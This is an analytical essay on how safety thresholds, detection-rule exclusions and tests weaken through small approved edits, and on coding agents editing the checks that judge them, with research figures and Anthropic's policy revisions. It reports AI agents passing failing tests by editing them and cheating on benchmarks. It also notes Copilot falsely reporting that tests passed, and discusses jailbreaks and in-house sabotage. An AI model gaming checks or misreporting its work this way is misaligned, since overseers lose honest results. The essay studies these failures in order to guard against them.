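| Commit message | Required refusal rate | Tolerated failures per 1,000 | Increase over the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original version) | 99.0% | 10 | |
| "Failures are all borderline requests" | 98.5% | 15 | 50% |
| "Unblock release, grader is flaky" | 98.0% | 20 | 33% |
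| "Match score of new model" | 97.5% | 25 | 25% |
| "Allow for harder requests added last week" | 97.0% | 30 | 20% |
| "Leave room for run-to-run noise" | 96.5% | 35 | 17% |

Each reviewer approves a commit that allows five more failures per 1,000. After five such commits in a year, the gate allows three and a half times as many failures as it did at the start. The last commit looks the most modest because the same increase is a smaller proportion of a larger total.

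Some of the reasons are good. If the team did add harder requests, a score of 97% on the new set may represent the same behaviour as 97.5% on the old one, and the fourth commit may not lower the requirement. Somebody would have to run the same model on both sets to find out.

If people edit the threshold only after a failure, chance alone can also push it down, even when the model has not changed. An assistant that refuses exactly 99% of such requests in the long run will, by chance, fail more than 10 of the 1,000 in about 42% of runs. The team will therefore see a good model blocked fairly often and will want to lower the threshold, while a lucky pass gives nobody a reason to raise it.

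### Whether policies become stricter or more relaxed

The best direct evidence on how common such edits are comes from Opdebeeck and colleagues, who found 6,103 commits that modified a policy file in their collection and labelled a random sample of 363 by purpose. A commit could have more than one label. Of the sampled commits, 21.2% made a policy stricter and 16.3% relaxed one. The largest group, 30.9%, reorganised the code without changing what it did. Opdebeeck and colleagues conclude that when a policy's behaviour changes, it tends to become stricter.

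That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the two percentages represent about 77 and 59 sampled commits. If tightening and loosening were equally common among all 6,103 commits, a sample of this size would still show a gap at least this large about one time in seven.

The sample also leaves out commits that create or delete a policy file, and any file that no longer existed at the time of the study. Deleting a policy relaxes it completely, so some of the largest relaxations are missing. But the tightenings that come from creating a policy are also missing, so it is hard to say which way the omissions bias the result. Bug fixes made up 17.4% of the sample, and few were also labeled stricter or more relaxed. Under the definition used here, a fix that changes which cases a policy catches must be a tightening, a weakening or a mixture, so the study probably undercounts all three.

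The one example of a stricter change that the paper prints shows how easily people misjudge the direction of an edit. It comes from a policy, written in Rego, that reports Linux virtual machines on which people can log in with a password. The commit adds the second of these lines:

```
  not vm.ssh_password_enabled == false
+ not vm.linux_config.disable_password_authentication == false
```

A Rego rule fires only if all its lines hold, as in the registry rule, so adding a line can only make it fire less often. Opdebeeck and colleagues instead explain that the new line makes the policy report a violation in more cases. For example, the old rule reports a machine that has `disable_password_authentication: false`, which leaves password login on, and no setting for `ssh_password_enabled`. The new rule does not report this machine, because the added line fails. As printed, the edit weakened the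 check, although another part of the same commit may have made up for it.

One wrong label hardly changes the totals, but it suggests that a code reviewer with ten minutes before a release could easily make the same mistake. The people who labelled the commits each had at least 13 years of programming experience and were examining the changes carefully.

Policy edits also tend to be part of large commits. Commits that touched a policy changed a median of about 8 policy lines and 148 other lines. A reviewer who gave every line of such a commit equal attention would spend about a twentieth of the time on the policy. In the median project, only a quarter of the developers had ever edited a policy file, so the reviewer may also have little experience with the policy language.

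### Exceptions that stay in force

The evidence on exceptions is clearer. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, followed nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack. When a rule keeps raising alarms about harmless software, its maintainers add an exclusion, which works like a waiver. In one real commit, from December 2022, a rule that reported the deletion of important scheduled tasks had been raising an alarm at every upgrade of Microsoft's Defender antivirus program. The maintainer defined a filter for accounts that belong to machines instead of people, and changed the rule's last line:

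```
- condition: selection
+ condition: selection and not filter
```

This repair is sensible, but it also weakens the rule, which now ignores every such deletion by a machine account, whatever the cause.

Over the nine years, 1,642 revisions added exclusions without adding anything to what the rule looked for, and 304 removed them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 86% ended with more than they started with. In 31% of the additions, the maintainer only appended a value to an existing list. This leaves the number of conditions in the rule unchanged, so a tool that compares the structure of two versions finds no difference.

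Dhananjeyan and Kumaran identified the additions with a program and checked it against 120 revisions that one of them had labelled by hand. When the program reported an added exclusion and the rater reached a verdict, the rater agreed 83% of the time. But for 27 revisions, the rater could not tell from the diff whether the rule had become narrower. The rater did not see the commit messages, which a reviewer normally would. Even so, a reader sometimes cannot judge whether an edit narrows or widens a rule without knowing the system it applies to.

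A rule with more exclusions can still catch more attacks than it used to. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, found that most of the rules that changed both gained and lost conditions over their lifetimes. One commit, for instance, extended a Sigma rule to cover another kind of event and added an exclusion to prevent false alarms from the new part. The ratio of 5.4 to 1 therefore describes exclusions, not the overall strength of the rules. It is compatible with the slight lean towards stricter policies that Opdebeeck and colleagues found, because a project can add checks and exceptions at the same time.

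The pressure to add exceptions is probably stronger for attack detection than for most safety gates, since nearly all the alarms are harmless. In one security centre that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite, 0.01% of alerts came from a real attack. Exceptions also build up in ordinary programming. Static analysers examine code without running it and warn about likely mistakes, and a developer can silence a warning by adding a comment to the code. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed ten Python projects over time and found that the number of these suppressions tended to keep rising.

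About half of the suppressions (50.8%) no longer silenced anything. For example, a developer might rename a badly named class but leave behind the comment that silenced the warning about its name. That comment still applies to whatever code appears there next. Among 1,537 suppression histories, Hu and colleagues found 59 in which a suppression later hid new warnings, at least 184 in all, apparently without anyone intending it. A waiver can thus let through a violation that did not exist when somebody approved the waiver, and the commit that introduces the violation need not change the rule or the waiver.

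Many exceptions are justified. Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, examined samples of suppressed warnings from Java projects and judged why each was suppressed. Only 4–5% of the warnings were plainly wrong. Another 61–68% were technically right but called for no change, for instance because they concerned test code or automatically generated files. The remaining 27–34% were correct warnings about problems that developers had put off fixing.

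The researchers made these judgements afterwards from the code, and most of the warnings concerned programming style and similar matters. People may take more care with safety waivers. If they take no more care, a company with 60 waivers would have between 16 and 20 that covered a real problem, and it would have to reopen all 60 to find them.

### How closely reviewers look at tests

If a team reviews its pull requests, a second person sees nearly all of these edits, but whether that person catches a lowered requirement depends on which files they examine closely. Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018), in *When Testing Meets Code Review*, analysed more than 300,000 code reviews from three large open-source projects. When a change contained both production code (the program itself) and tests, 43% of the production files received at least one comment, compared with 29% of the test files, which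 made the odds of a comment 1.9 times as high for production files. The tests deserved just as much attention, because the researchers found that whether a file was a test had almost no bearing on whether it would turn out to have defects.

Reviewers commented on 48% of the files in changes that contained only tests, slightly more than in changes that contained only production code. Reviewers are evidently willing to discuss tests, but they do so less when the change also includes production code. A developer who loosens a test to get a change through will normally edit the test and the production code in the same pull request, where the test gets less attention.

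Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on six GitHub projects in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* and found a smaller gap. In changes with both production and test files, 35.9% of production files and 26.7% of test files received a comment, so the odds of a comment were 1.54 times as high for production files.

They also compared reviews before and after each project adopted GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service, to see whether people look less closely at tests once a machine runs them. Across all six projects there was no clear shift. When they left out Visual Studio Code, where fewer than 1% of review comments had ever concerned tests, attention moved towards production code immediately after adoption, with no further trend. This second result is less convincing because they left the project out after seeing the first. In two projects, Pandas and Spark, reviewers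 commented less on tests after the change, while in three others the typical test file received no comments either before or after. These results give some support to the worry that automated checks replace human review of tests, but the support comes mainly from two projects.

Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer who reads a test carefully and finds nothing wrong may not write anything. The order in which people read is another clue. According to *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), reviewers commented on all the test files before any production file in 29% of the reviews that contained both, excluding those that simply followed alphabetical order. Most of the others started with production code. In an experiment in *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, 2019), developers who started with the tests found more defects in them and the same proportion of defects in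 the production code, but noticed fewer maintainability problems in the production code. Despite that drawback, a team can get better review of its tests by having reviewers read them first.

These figures do not extend to configuration files, which usually hold the thresholds, the waivers and the choice between `deny` and `warn`. Spadini and colleagues excluded such files, and Sun and colleagues dropped every pull request that changed only configuration or documentation. Without a study of configuration reviews, reviewers might plausibly look less carefully at a changed number than at a changed test because there is so little to read, or more carefully because a single number is easy to understand.

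### Whether approved steps can add up to an unapproved change

The five commits that took the gate from 99% to 96.5% suggest a more general argument:

1. A reviewer sees each commit as a difference from the version just before it.
2. If the difference is small and the reason is good, the reviewer approves it.
3. Later commits seldom reverse the change.
4. Nobody compares the current version with the last one that somebody judged to be safe.
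5. A requirement can therefore fall a long way without anyone having agreed to the whole fall.

The first premise describes how a pull request normally looks. The second is plausible, but it assumes that reviewers judge the size of the step rather than the level it leads to. A reviewer who considers whether half a point matters may well decide five times in a row that it doesn't. The same reviewer might refuse at once if asked to release an assistant that answers 35 of every 1,000 dangerous requests. If each reviewer considered the new level on its merits, then somebody did agree to 96.5%, and the argument fails. But the size of the step is obvious in a diff, while judging the level requires the hazard analysis, which is usually in another file.

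The evidence for the third premise is strong for exclusions in Sigma. For policies in general, the sample from Opdebeeck and colleagues gives no sign that relaxations outnumber tightenings. But the argument needs only one important requirement that people keep loosening and nobody tightens. A new rule about encrypted storage does nothing to restore the refusal threshold, so one requirement can steadily weaken even when tightenings balance relaxations across the whole repository.

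The team controls whether the fourth premise holds. If it tags reviewed versions in Git, a diff against the last version that had a proper safety review will show the old requirement of 99% and the current 96.5% on adjacent lines.

Defenders of version control can reply that the same history makes mistakes easy to undo. Every earlier version is still in the repository, and restoring 99% means editing one line. Long and Evans found a median time to restoration of 114.5 hours, or less than five days, among the Sigma revisions that somebody later undid.

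That median covers only the changes that people undid. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran therefore followed every exclusion from the day it appeared, including those nobody removed. They estimate that 86.7% were still in force after three years. About three-quarters of the removals came within the first year and hardly any came after two years, so an exclusion that lasts two years will probably stay.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that this happens because people review a rule when it raises an alarm, and an exclusion stops the alarm that would have prompted a review. They did not test this explanation, and their data cannot distinguish it from a more innocent one, that most of the exclusions are correct and ought to stay. If people reviewed the riskiest exclusions first, one would expect exclusions to disappear sooner when no other rule in the collection covered the same attack technique. They checked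 this and found no difference, but only 71 exclusions had no other rule covering the technique, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

One Sigma rule shows that a change can be well documented and still not be reversed. The rule reports programs that load a Windows component for handling backup copies of files, which ransomware often does just before it encrypts a disk. In October 2022 the maintainers excluded everything in the "Program Files" folders, where most Windows software is installed. They did so knowingly, and a comment in the rule tells users to replace this exclusion with one for the particular programs they have, such as their backup software. Three and a half years later, the exclusion and the comment were both still there. A company that downloads the rules automatically and never reads the diff will not notice the weakening, which arrives in the same way as the new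 default in the content filter.

A lowered requirement also becomes harder to reverse over time, because people build on it. Suppose the assistant's refusal rate has slipped to 96.8% by the time somebody notices the five commits. Restoring the old threshold still takes a one-line change, but the gate will then block every release, including urgent repairs, until the company has trained or configured the assistant to refuse more reliably. That could take weeks, and the company will be tempted to lower the threshold again in the meantime.

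## When coding agents edit the tests and rules that judge them

A team that lowers a threshold to avoid weeks of retraining at least knows what it has done. Many teams now hand a failing build to a coding agent and tell it to make the checks pass, and they may never find out how it did so. Suppose the hospital's code logs doctors out after 60 minutes, while a test expects 30. The agent can correct the code:

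```
- SESSION_TIMEOUT_MINUTES = 60
+ SESSION_TIMEOUT_MINUTES = 30
```

It can also change the test:

```
- assert session_timeout() == 30
+ assert session_timeout() == 60
```

The build passes CI either way. Changing the test weakens it if the hospital still wants a 30-minute limit and corrects it if the hospital has moved to 60 minutes. The agent can't tell which limit people intend from an instruction to make the checks pass.

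There is reason to expect that coding agents will often change a failing test instead of fixing the code. An agent runs the tests, reads the failures, edits some files and repeats until everything passes. Changing an expected value takes one line, repairing the code may take hundreds, and in an ordinary repository the agent has permission to do either. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic and others have seen agents get failing tests to pass by editing or deleting them. People under deadline pressure do this too, so a team deciding whether to use agents needs to know whether agents do it more.

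### What agents do to tests in real projects

Milanese and colleagues have the best field evidence on this. They collected 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. In 18,375 of them, a branch name, label or author line showed that one of five coding agents had taken part. The rest had no such trace, but agents probably helped with some of them too.

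Projects differ greatly in how much they test, so the researchers compared agent-supported requests with the others within each project and adjusted for the size of the change. With all projects combined, 60.1% of agent-supported requests and 59.4% of the others changed test code, but within a typical project, the figures were 55.0% and 45.8%.

| What the request does to tests | Odds ratio, agent-supported against other requests | Difference per 100 requests |
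|---|---|---|
| Adds at least one | 1.50–1.58 | 7 to 10 more |
| Modifies at least one | 0.70–0.76 | 5 to 8 fewer |
| Deletes at least one | 0.51–0.77 | 1 to 4 fewer |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Deleting tests is the crudest way to weaken a test suite, and it was less common in agent-supported requests, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

The ranges cover three situations. The gap in deletions is smallest when the test covers code that the same request changes, which is where we would expect the most trouble if the argument were right. In that situation the odds ratio is 0.77, with deletions in 3.7% of agent-supported requests and 4.6% of the others. The reason is probably innocent, since anyone who removes a function has to remove its test too.

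An agent can also keep a test but remove its assertions, the lines that state what must be true. Among modified tests, 14.0% had an assertion removed or rewritten in agent-supported requests, compared with 13.9% in the others. Only 0.79% of modified tests in agent-supported requests lost every check of their own, compared with 0.49% in the others. A few projects account for most of these losses, and the statistical model estimates a lower rate for agents than for developers in a typical project. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data don't establish whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

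These figures cannot show several kinds of weakening. If an agent changed `assert usable_answers == 0` to `assert usable_answers <= 2`, the study would record one assertion removed and one added, as it would for a stricter rewrite. The researchers measured only Java code, so they would also have missed a lower threshold or a switch from `deny` to `warn` in a configuration file.

The study also leaves out every edit that reviewers rejected. How many they rejected depends on how carefully they looked, and there are signs that they didn't look very carefully. Half of the agent-supported requests merged within 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for the others. The median project had three contributors and three stars on GitHub, so most of these teams were probably not working to a safety standard.

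### New tests that check little

Adding a test makes a requirement safer only if the test can fail. Agents do slightly better than people on the simplest measure, which is whether the test contains a check at all. Milanese and colleagues found no check in the body of 6.4% of the tests that agent-supported requests added, compared with 10.6% for other requests. Part of the gap may arise because developers more often put checks in shared helper functions, where the study did not count them.

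A test can contain many checks and still miss a serious fault. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, deliberately damages a function and checks whether the agent's new tests fail. In one task, the damaged mail-processing function did nothing and returned 0. GPT-5.4 had tested only a case in which 0 was the right answer, so its test passed. The researchers repeatedly saw agents test what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. This is a problem for safety requirements because most of them are prohibitions.

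In *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote tests for recent code changes. The tests that passed detected only 55–57% of the small faults the researchers planted.

Mocks are another way for a test to check less than it appears to. A mock is a stand-in for part of a program that lets a test run without, for example, a database or a network. In a test of the filter that screens the assistant's answers, a developer might replace the filter with a mock that always returns "blocked". The test would then pass whatever the real filter did. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.2 million commits from 2025 in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest.

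That comparison pools projects, which can mislead, as the Java study showed. In projects with more agent activity, the gap was a little smaller, at 36% against 28%. Within Java projects, Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference in how often new tests create mocks, though their estimate is imprecise. Mocks are often the right choice, and neither study judged whether any particular mock hid a problem.

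Coverage, the share of lines that some test executes, is easier to measure. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied 4,882 Java and Python pull requests by agents. Of those that changed the program, 50.4% changed no tests. When merged requests included test changes, the changes raised coverage of the new code in only 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python cases. Some of the Java code was already fully covered, so its coverage could not rise. In three-quarters of the Python requests without a gain, the agent added new tests, but they did not execute the uncovered lines it had written.

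Error handling had the lowest test coverage. Tests did not execute 81% of the new Python lines in blocks that catch errors. A gate that should fail closed depends on these lines when a server is down or a log file is missing, so a team could have an otherwise well-tested gate whose most important branch has never run.

Dipongkor and colleagues had no human comparison group, so these figures are not evidence that agents are worse than people. Milanese and colleagues had one, and found no clear difference in how well agents and people covered the production code they changed. The exception was requests that changed only tests, where agents' tests covered 44.5% of the code they touched, compared with 55.6% for people's tests, but only 11 projects had requests of both kinds.

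### Old tests that still pass

A test can also lose its value even if nobody edits it. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to jsoup, a Java library for handling web pages, that altered where the library puts line breaks. One existing test removed all line breaks before comparing the result with the expected text, so it still passed but no longer checked the layout that had changed. The developer noticed this and rewrote the test.

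The researchers took 314 such changes from ten Java projects, removed the developers' edits to the tests, and asked coding agents to identify which tests needed attention. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of relevant tests that an agent found with the share of its picks that were relevant. Seven combinations of agent and model scored between 45.7% and 49.4%. They averaged about 36% on tests that still passed but were outdated. The agents mostly ran the tests, fixed whatever failed and stopped.

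The chemist's edit to SR-014 creates this situation because all two hundred old requests still pass, so an agent that waits for a failure finds nothing to repair. A suspect link would help only if somebody treated it as unfinished work, or the agent had instructions to do so.

The result also makes it less clear that the lower modification rate in the Java study is a good sign. Agents may be leaving sound tests alone, but Shang and colleagues give some reason to suspect that they are overlooking tests a developer would have updated.

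### How often agents cheat in benchmarks

Researchers call it "reward hacking" when an agent earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the work. Tampering with tests is one form. Three benchmarks from the second half of 2026 give very different rates.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could submit code that failed the test or report the fault. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had judges decide whether each final solution relied on one. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gave fourteen models long engineering tasks and searched every trial for attempts to get the score without doing the work.

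| Benchmark | Situation | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Vaid | One model, working alone | 7% |
| Vaid | Agents working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Vaid | Agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted | 94% |
| Vaid | Claude Opus 5.5, with a teammate's accepted cheat in view | 0 of 84 |
| *BAITBENCH* | Tasks with planted shortcuts | 57.1% of judgements |
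| *OWE-Bench* | Long engineering tasks | 1.3% of trials (5.3% for the worst model) |

The jump from 7% to 44% should worry anyone who runs a gate, because the added sentence nearly describes what a gate does. A teammate's example could plausibly have a similar effect in a repository, where agents can read merged commits and may take a merged cheat as an accepted one. This is an extrapolation, because Vaid tested shared records of submissions, not Git histories. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

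How often an agent cheats depends at least as much on the model as on the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while three OpenAI models cheated in 58%, 86% and 96% of cases after seeing a single accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A team therefore can't assume that one model's low cheating rate will hold for the next version or in a different setting.

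The benchmark rates are compatible with the reassuring field results. Vaid made the conflict unavoidable, whereas most failing tests in a real project can be passed by fixing the code. If one change in 100 involved an impossible test, and agents cheated on 44% of those, fewer than one change in 200 would contain a cheat. Reviewers would remove some of these before merging. Developers also choose which tasks to give agents, and may keep the awkward ones for themselves. The Java study could also count only visible changes, such as a missing assertion, whereas a benchmark can count any forbidden solution.

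Safety gates may be more like the benchmarks than like the average Java project. If the assistant refuses 96.8% of dangerous requests and the gate requires 99%, no quick edit to the code will legitimately close the gap. An agent with a deadline and write access to the threshold is in much the same position as Vaid's agents were with the faulty test.

### Safety rules in AGENTS.md

The benchmarks give limited grounds for relying on a rule such as "never weaken a test to make it pass" in the agent's instruction file, such as AGENTS.md. All of Vaid's agents had instructions not to cheat, and in *BAITBENCH* a prompt that stressed valid work lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

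Few projects seem to use these files for such rules. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 public repositories. Developers edited the files often, usually in short bursts of small additions, and seldom deleted anything. When the researchers classified the contents, they found instructions about testing in 75.9% of the files and mentions of security in only 14.8%. Security is not the same as safety, and the study has no category for safety requirements, but a typical file seems to have instructions for running the tests without identifying the harms they guard against. A file containing only "all tests must pass before you finish" may even make an agent behave worse, given the effect of a similar sentence in Vaid's experiments.

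*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested how reliably agents follow an unambiguous rule by telling Claude Code to start every new or changed function with a fixed comment. Across 1,650 sessions, agents without the instruction never wrote the comment. With a single instruction file, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in 54.9% of functions, Sonnet 4.6 in 67.7% and Opus 4.7 in 82.0%. The Opus 4.7 figure comes from a newer version of Claude Code, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two.

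McMillan found that compliance did not detectably change with the file's length (25 to 500 lines), the rule's position, the number of files, or whether another file contradicted the rule. Developers often try to improve compliance by changing the first two, shortening the file or moving the important rule to the top. The task mattered much more. Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule in 84.4% of functions when it built a button and in 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the first omission typically at the fourth function. McMillan noticed this decline only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test.

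A coding agent might follow a rule about nerve agents more reliably than one requiring a comment that served no purpose in the program, and newer models may do better. But even 95% compliance would be too low for a rule that has to hold every time. A short script could check for the comment in every function. For the safety tests, a team can block edits through the agent's permissions and keep the sentence in AGENTS.md to explain why.

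### One agent for the specification, the code and the tests

Protecting the tests from later edits does not help if they were wrong from the start. In spec-driven development, one agent may draft the specification, write the code and then write the tests. If it misunderstands the requirement when drafting the specification, it can carry the mistake into the code and the tests.

Suppose a safety officer at the hospital asks for terminals to log out "after 30 minutes without activity", meaning that nobody has touched the keyboard or mouse. The agent takes activity to mean any request from the terminal to the server. It writes that definition into the specification, builds the timer to match, and tests that a terminal logs out after sending no requests for 30 minutes. But the prescribing page sends a request every five minutes to refresh, so if a doctor walks away with that page open, the terminal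 stays logged in all night. The specification, code and tests agree, the trace links are valid, and a check for drift finds nothing.

Having different people write the code and the tests gives some protection, because a mistake goes unnoticed only if both people make it. If each independently misreads one requirement in 20, both will make the same mistake on at most one in 400, on average. When one agent writes both the code and the tests, the rate of unnoticed mistakes can stay near one in 20, however many tests it writes.

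Real readers' mistakes are not independent, though. An ambiguous sentence can mislead two people in the same way, and two language models trained on similar text may share more blind spots than two people do. The arithmetic therefore doesn't show how much it helps to have a second model write the tests. *SWE Atlas* includes some cases where an agent tested the wrong scenario because it had misunderstood the codebase, but it doesn't measure how often a second agent would have made the same error.

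An easier protection is for the person who wants the requirement to write two or three concrete cases before the agent starts. "A doctor leaves at 14:00 with the prescribing page open; at 14:30 the terminal must be locked" takes a minute to write and would have exposed the mistake about activity. The safety officer can write it without reading any code, but somebody has to make sure the agent's tests include the case and the agent can't alter it.

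### Review when output doubles

All these problems leave more for reviewers to catch. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The company roughly reached the goal in April 2026. By then, total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

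| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

About half of all requests got a human approval without a comment, both before and after. Because fewer requests had any human review afterward, these approvals rose from a little over half of human reviews to roughly 70%. Some reviewers may have read the request carefully before approving it.

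Reviewers apparently let AI-written code through because there were too many requests to review, not because they trusted it more. Among requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This is good evidence that the new code was not full of obvious bugs. It is much weaker evidence about safety requirements, because people reverse changes that cause visible trouble, and a gate that has become too permissive seldom causes any.

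The company's experience may be extreme, because it gave staff unlimited AI tools and pushed staff to use them. Evidence from public repositories is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in the open-source repositories of AI developers and of other organisations with AI projects. A second person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the contributors were. The review rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate was already low, at about 50%, in early 2024, before such agents were in use. In a different sample of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed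 without explicit review.

Some teams merge agents' changes without running automated checks. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 6,819 accepted pull requests by agents. Less experienced contributors merged 19.1% of theirs without running any checks, compared with 11.2% for the most experienced fifth. Others merged with checks still failing. In one Microsoft project, Copilot reported that all tests were passing when they were not, and after several more attempts the developer accepted the change with two checks still failing. Merging despite a failed check can be reasonable if the failure is unrelated to the change, but a person has to establish that it is.

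At the company that He and colleagues studied, a change lowering a refusal threshold would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of getting no human review if it had been treated like an average pull request. The researchers advise companies to decide in advance which changes may merge without human review. A safety team's list of changes that need human review would include edits to requirements, thresholds, waivers, safety tests and the agents' own instruction files. These are a small part of most repositories, so the rule is practical. The median reviewer at the company commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, so giving safety files more attention would probably mean giving other files less.

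## Safety frameworks issued in numbered versions

The thresholds and waivers in a repository implement decisions made elsewhere. At the leading AI developers, many of the most important decisions come from a safety framework, the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

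A framework looks much like a requirement under version control. It has a version number, usually a list of changes, and sometimes a marked-up comparison with the previous text. But no program checks models against it, so a model that falls short is released unless people at the company stop the release.

### What a version number and a changelog add

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is at version 3.4, the ninth version since 2023. Readers can use the version numbers and dates to tell which rules applied when a model was released, and a changelog at the back gives reasons for most of the changes. On a separate web page, Anthropic (2026) links to the old versions and to some redlines, the lawyers' equivalent of diffs, with deleted words struck out and new ones marked. Anthropic has posted redlines for version 2.2 and for each version from 3.1 on, but not for versions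 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0.

The missing redlines matter because a changelog contains only what its author thought worth listing. On the web page, Anthropic describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions a new commitment to reconsider its capability thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. The page doesn't mention, as the changelog inside the policy does, that Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

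The changelog for version 2.0 has a larger omission. According to Williams and Freund, the first RSP let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this escape clause to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. None of the changelog's eleven headed entries for version 2.0 mentions the clause. Anthropic presents the entries as the most notable changes, and in 2024 the situation the clause covers may have seemed remote. But Anthropic later used a similar argument to drop its pause commitment altogether.

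A framework's history also lacks test results. When the nerve-agent gate blocks a release, the CI server logs the failure, and somebody has to change a file to get past it. When a company breaks its framework, there is a public record only if the company writes one. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the first RSP, including finishing a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. The new version doubled the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the short cycle pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly, which would have been a reason to change the interval even if it had met the deadline.

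The people who apply the policy also play a large part in writing it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it and decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for a release to go ahead. The officer also settles questions of interpretation. A change to the text needs the approval of the board, which consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The policy doesn't require this approval for a change of interpretation.

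### The footnote about insiders

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. It changed one footnote in the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of a model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who has them can run the model without the company's filters.

The old footnote explicitly excluded one kind of attacker from the standard, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excludes all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, a term that covers employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3.

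This change weakens the standard. Security that would stop an outside gang but not a dishonest engineer with access used to fall short, and now it passes. Anthropic describes the change on its web page as "a minor revision".

Anthropic's reasons concern the harms ASL-3 was meant to prevent. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic worried that many people would get an unfiltered model. It thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the filters on nearly any request, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For automated AI research, Anthropic worried that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which does not require anyone to steal the model.

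Critics objected at the time that Anthropic had not said what share of its staff had such access. If most engineers had it, the exclusion was large. Criminals also often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that ignores what insiders can do may not be safe from outsiders either. Finally, ASL-3 had to suffice until a model reached the next threshold, by which time the weights would be far more valuable to a thief. This objection is difficult to answer, because Anthropic's reasons apply better to the least capable models in that range than to the most capable.

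Anthropic considered the weakening as a safety matter and published an argument for it. But outsiders cannot tell from the record whether Anthropic's security met the old standard on 13 May. If it did, the edit probably corrected an overly broad rule. If it did not, Anthropic may have lowered the standard to what it could achieve before the launch. A gate would have recorded whether the security passed or failed the old standard, whereas the redline shows only the old and new texts.

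### Dropping the commitment to pause

The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Anthropic now promises some measures, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, whatever its competitors do. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

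The main argument is that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The strength of this argument depends on how close the competitors are. In the policy, Anthropic still promises that if it has a clear lead, it will delay development until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone.

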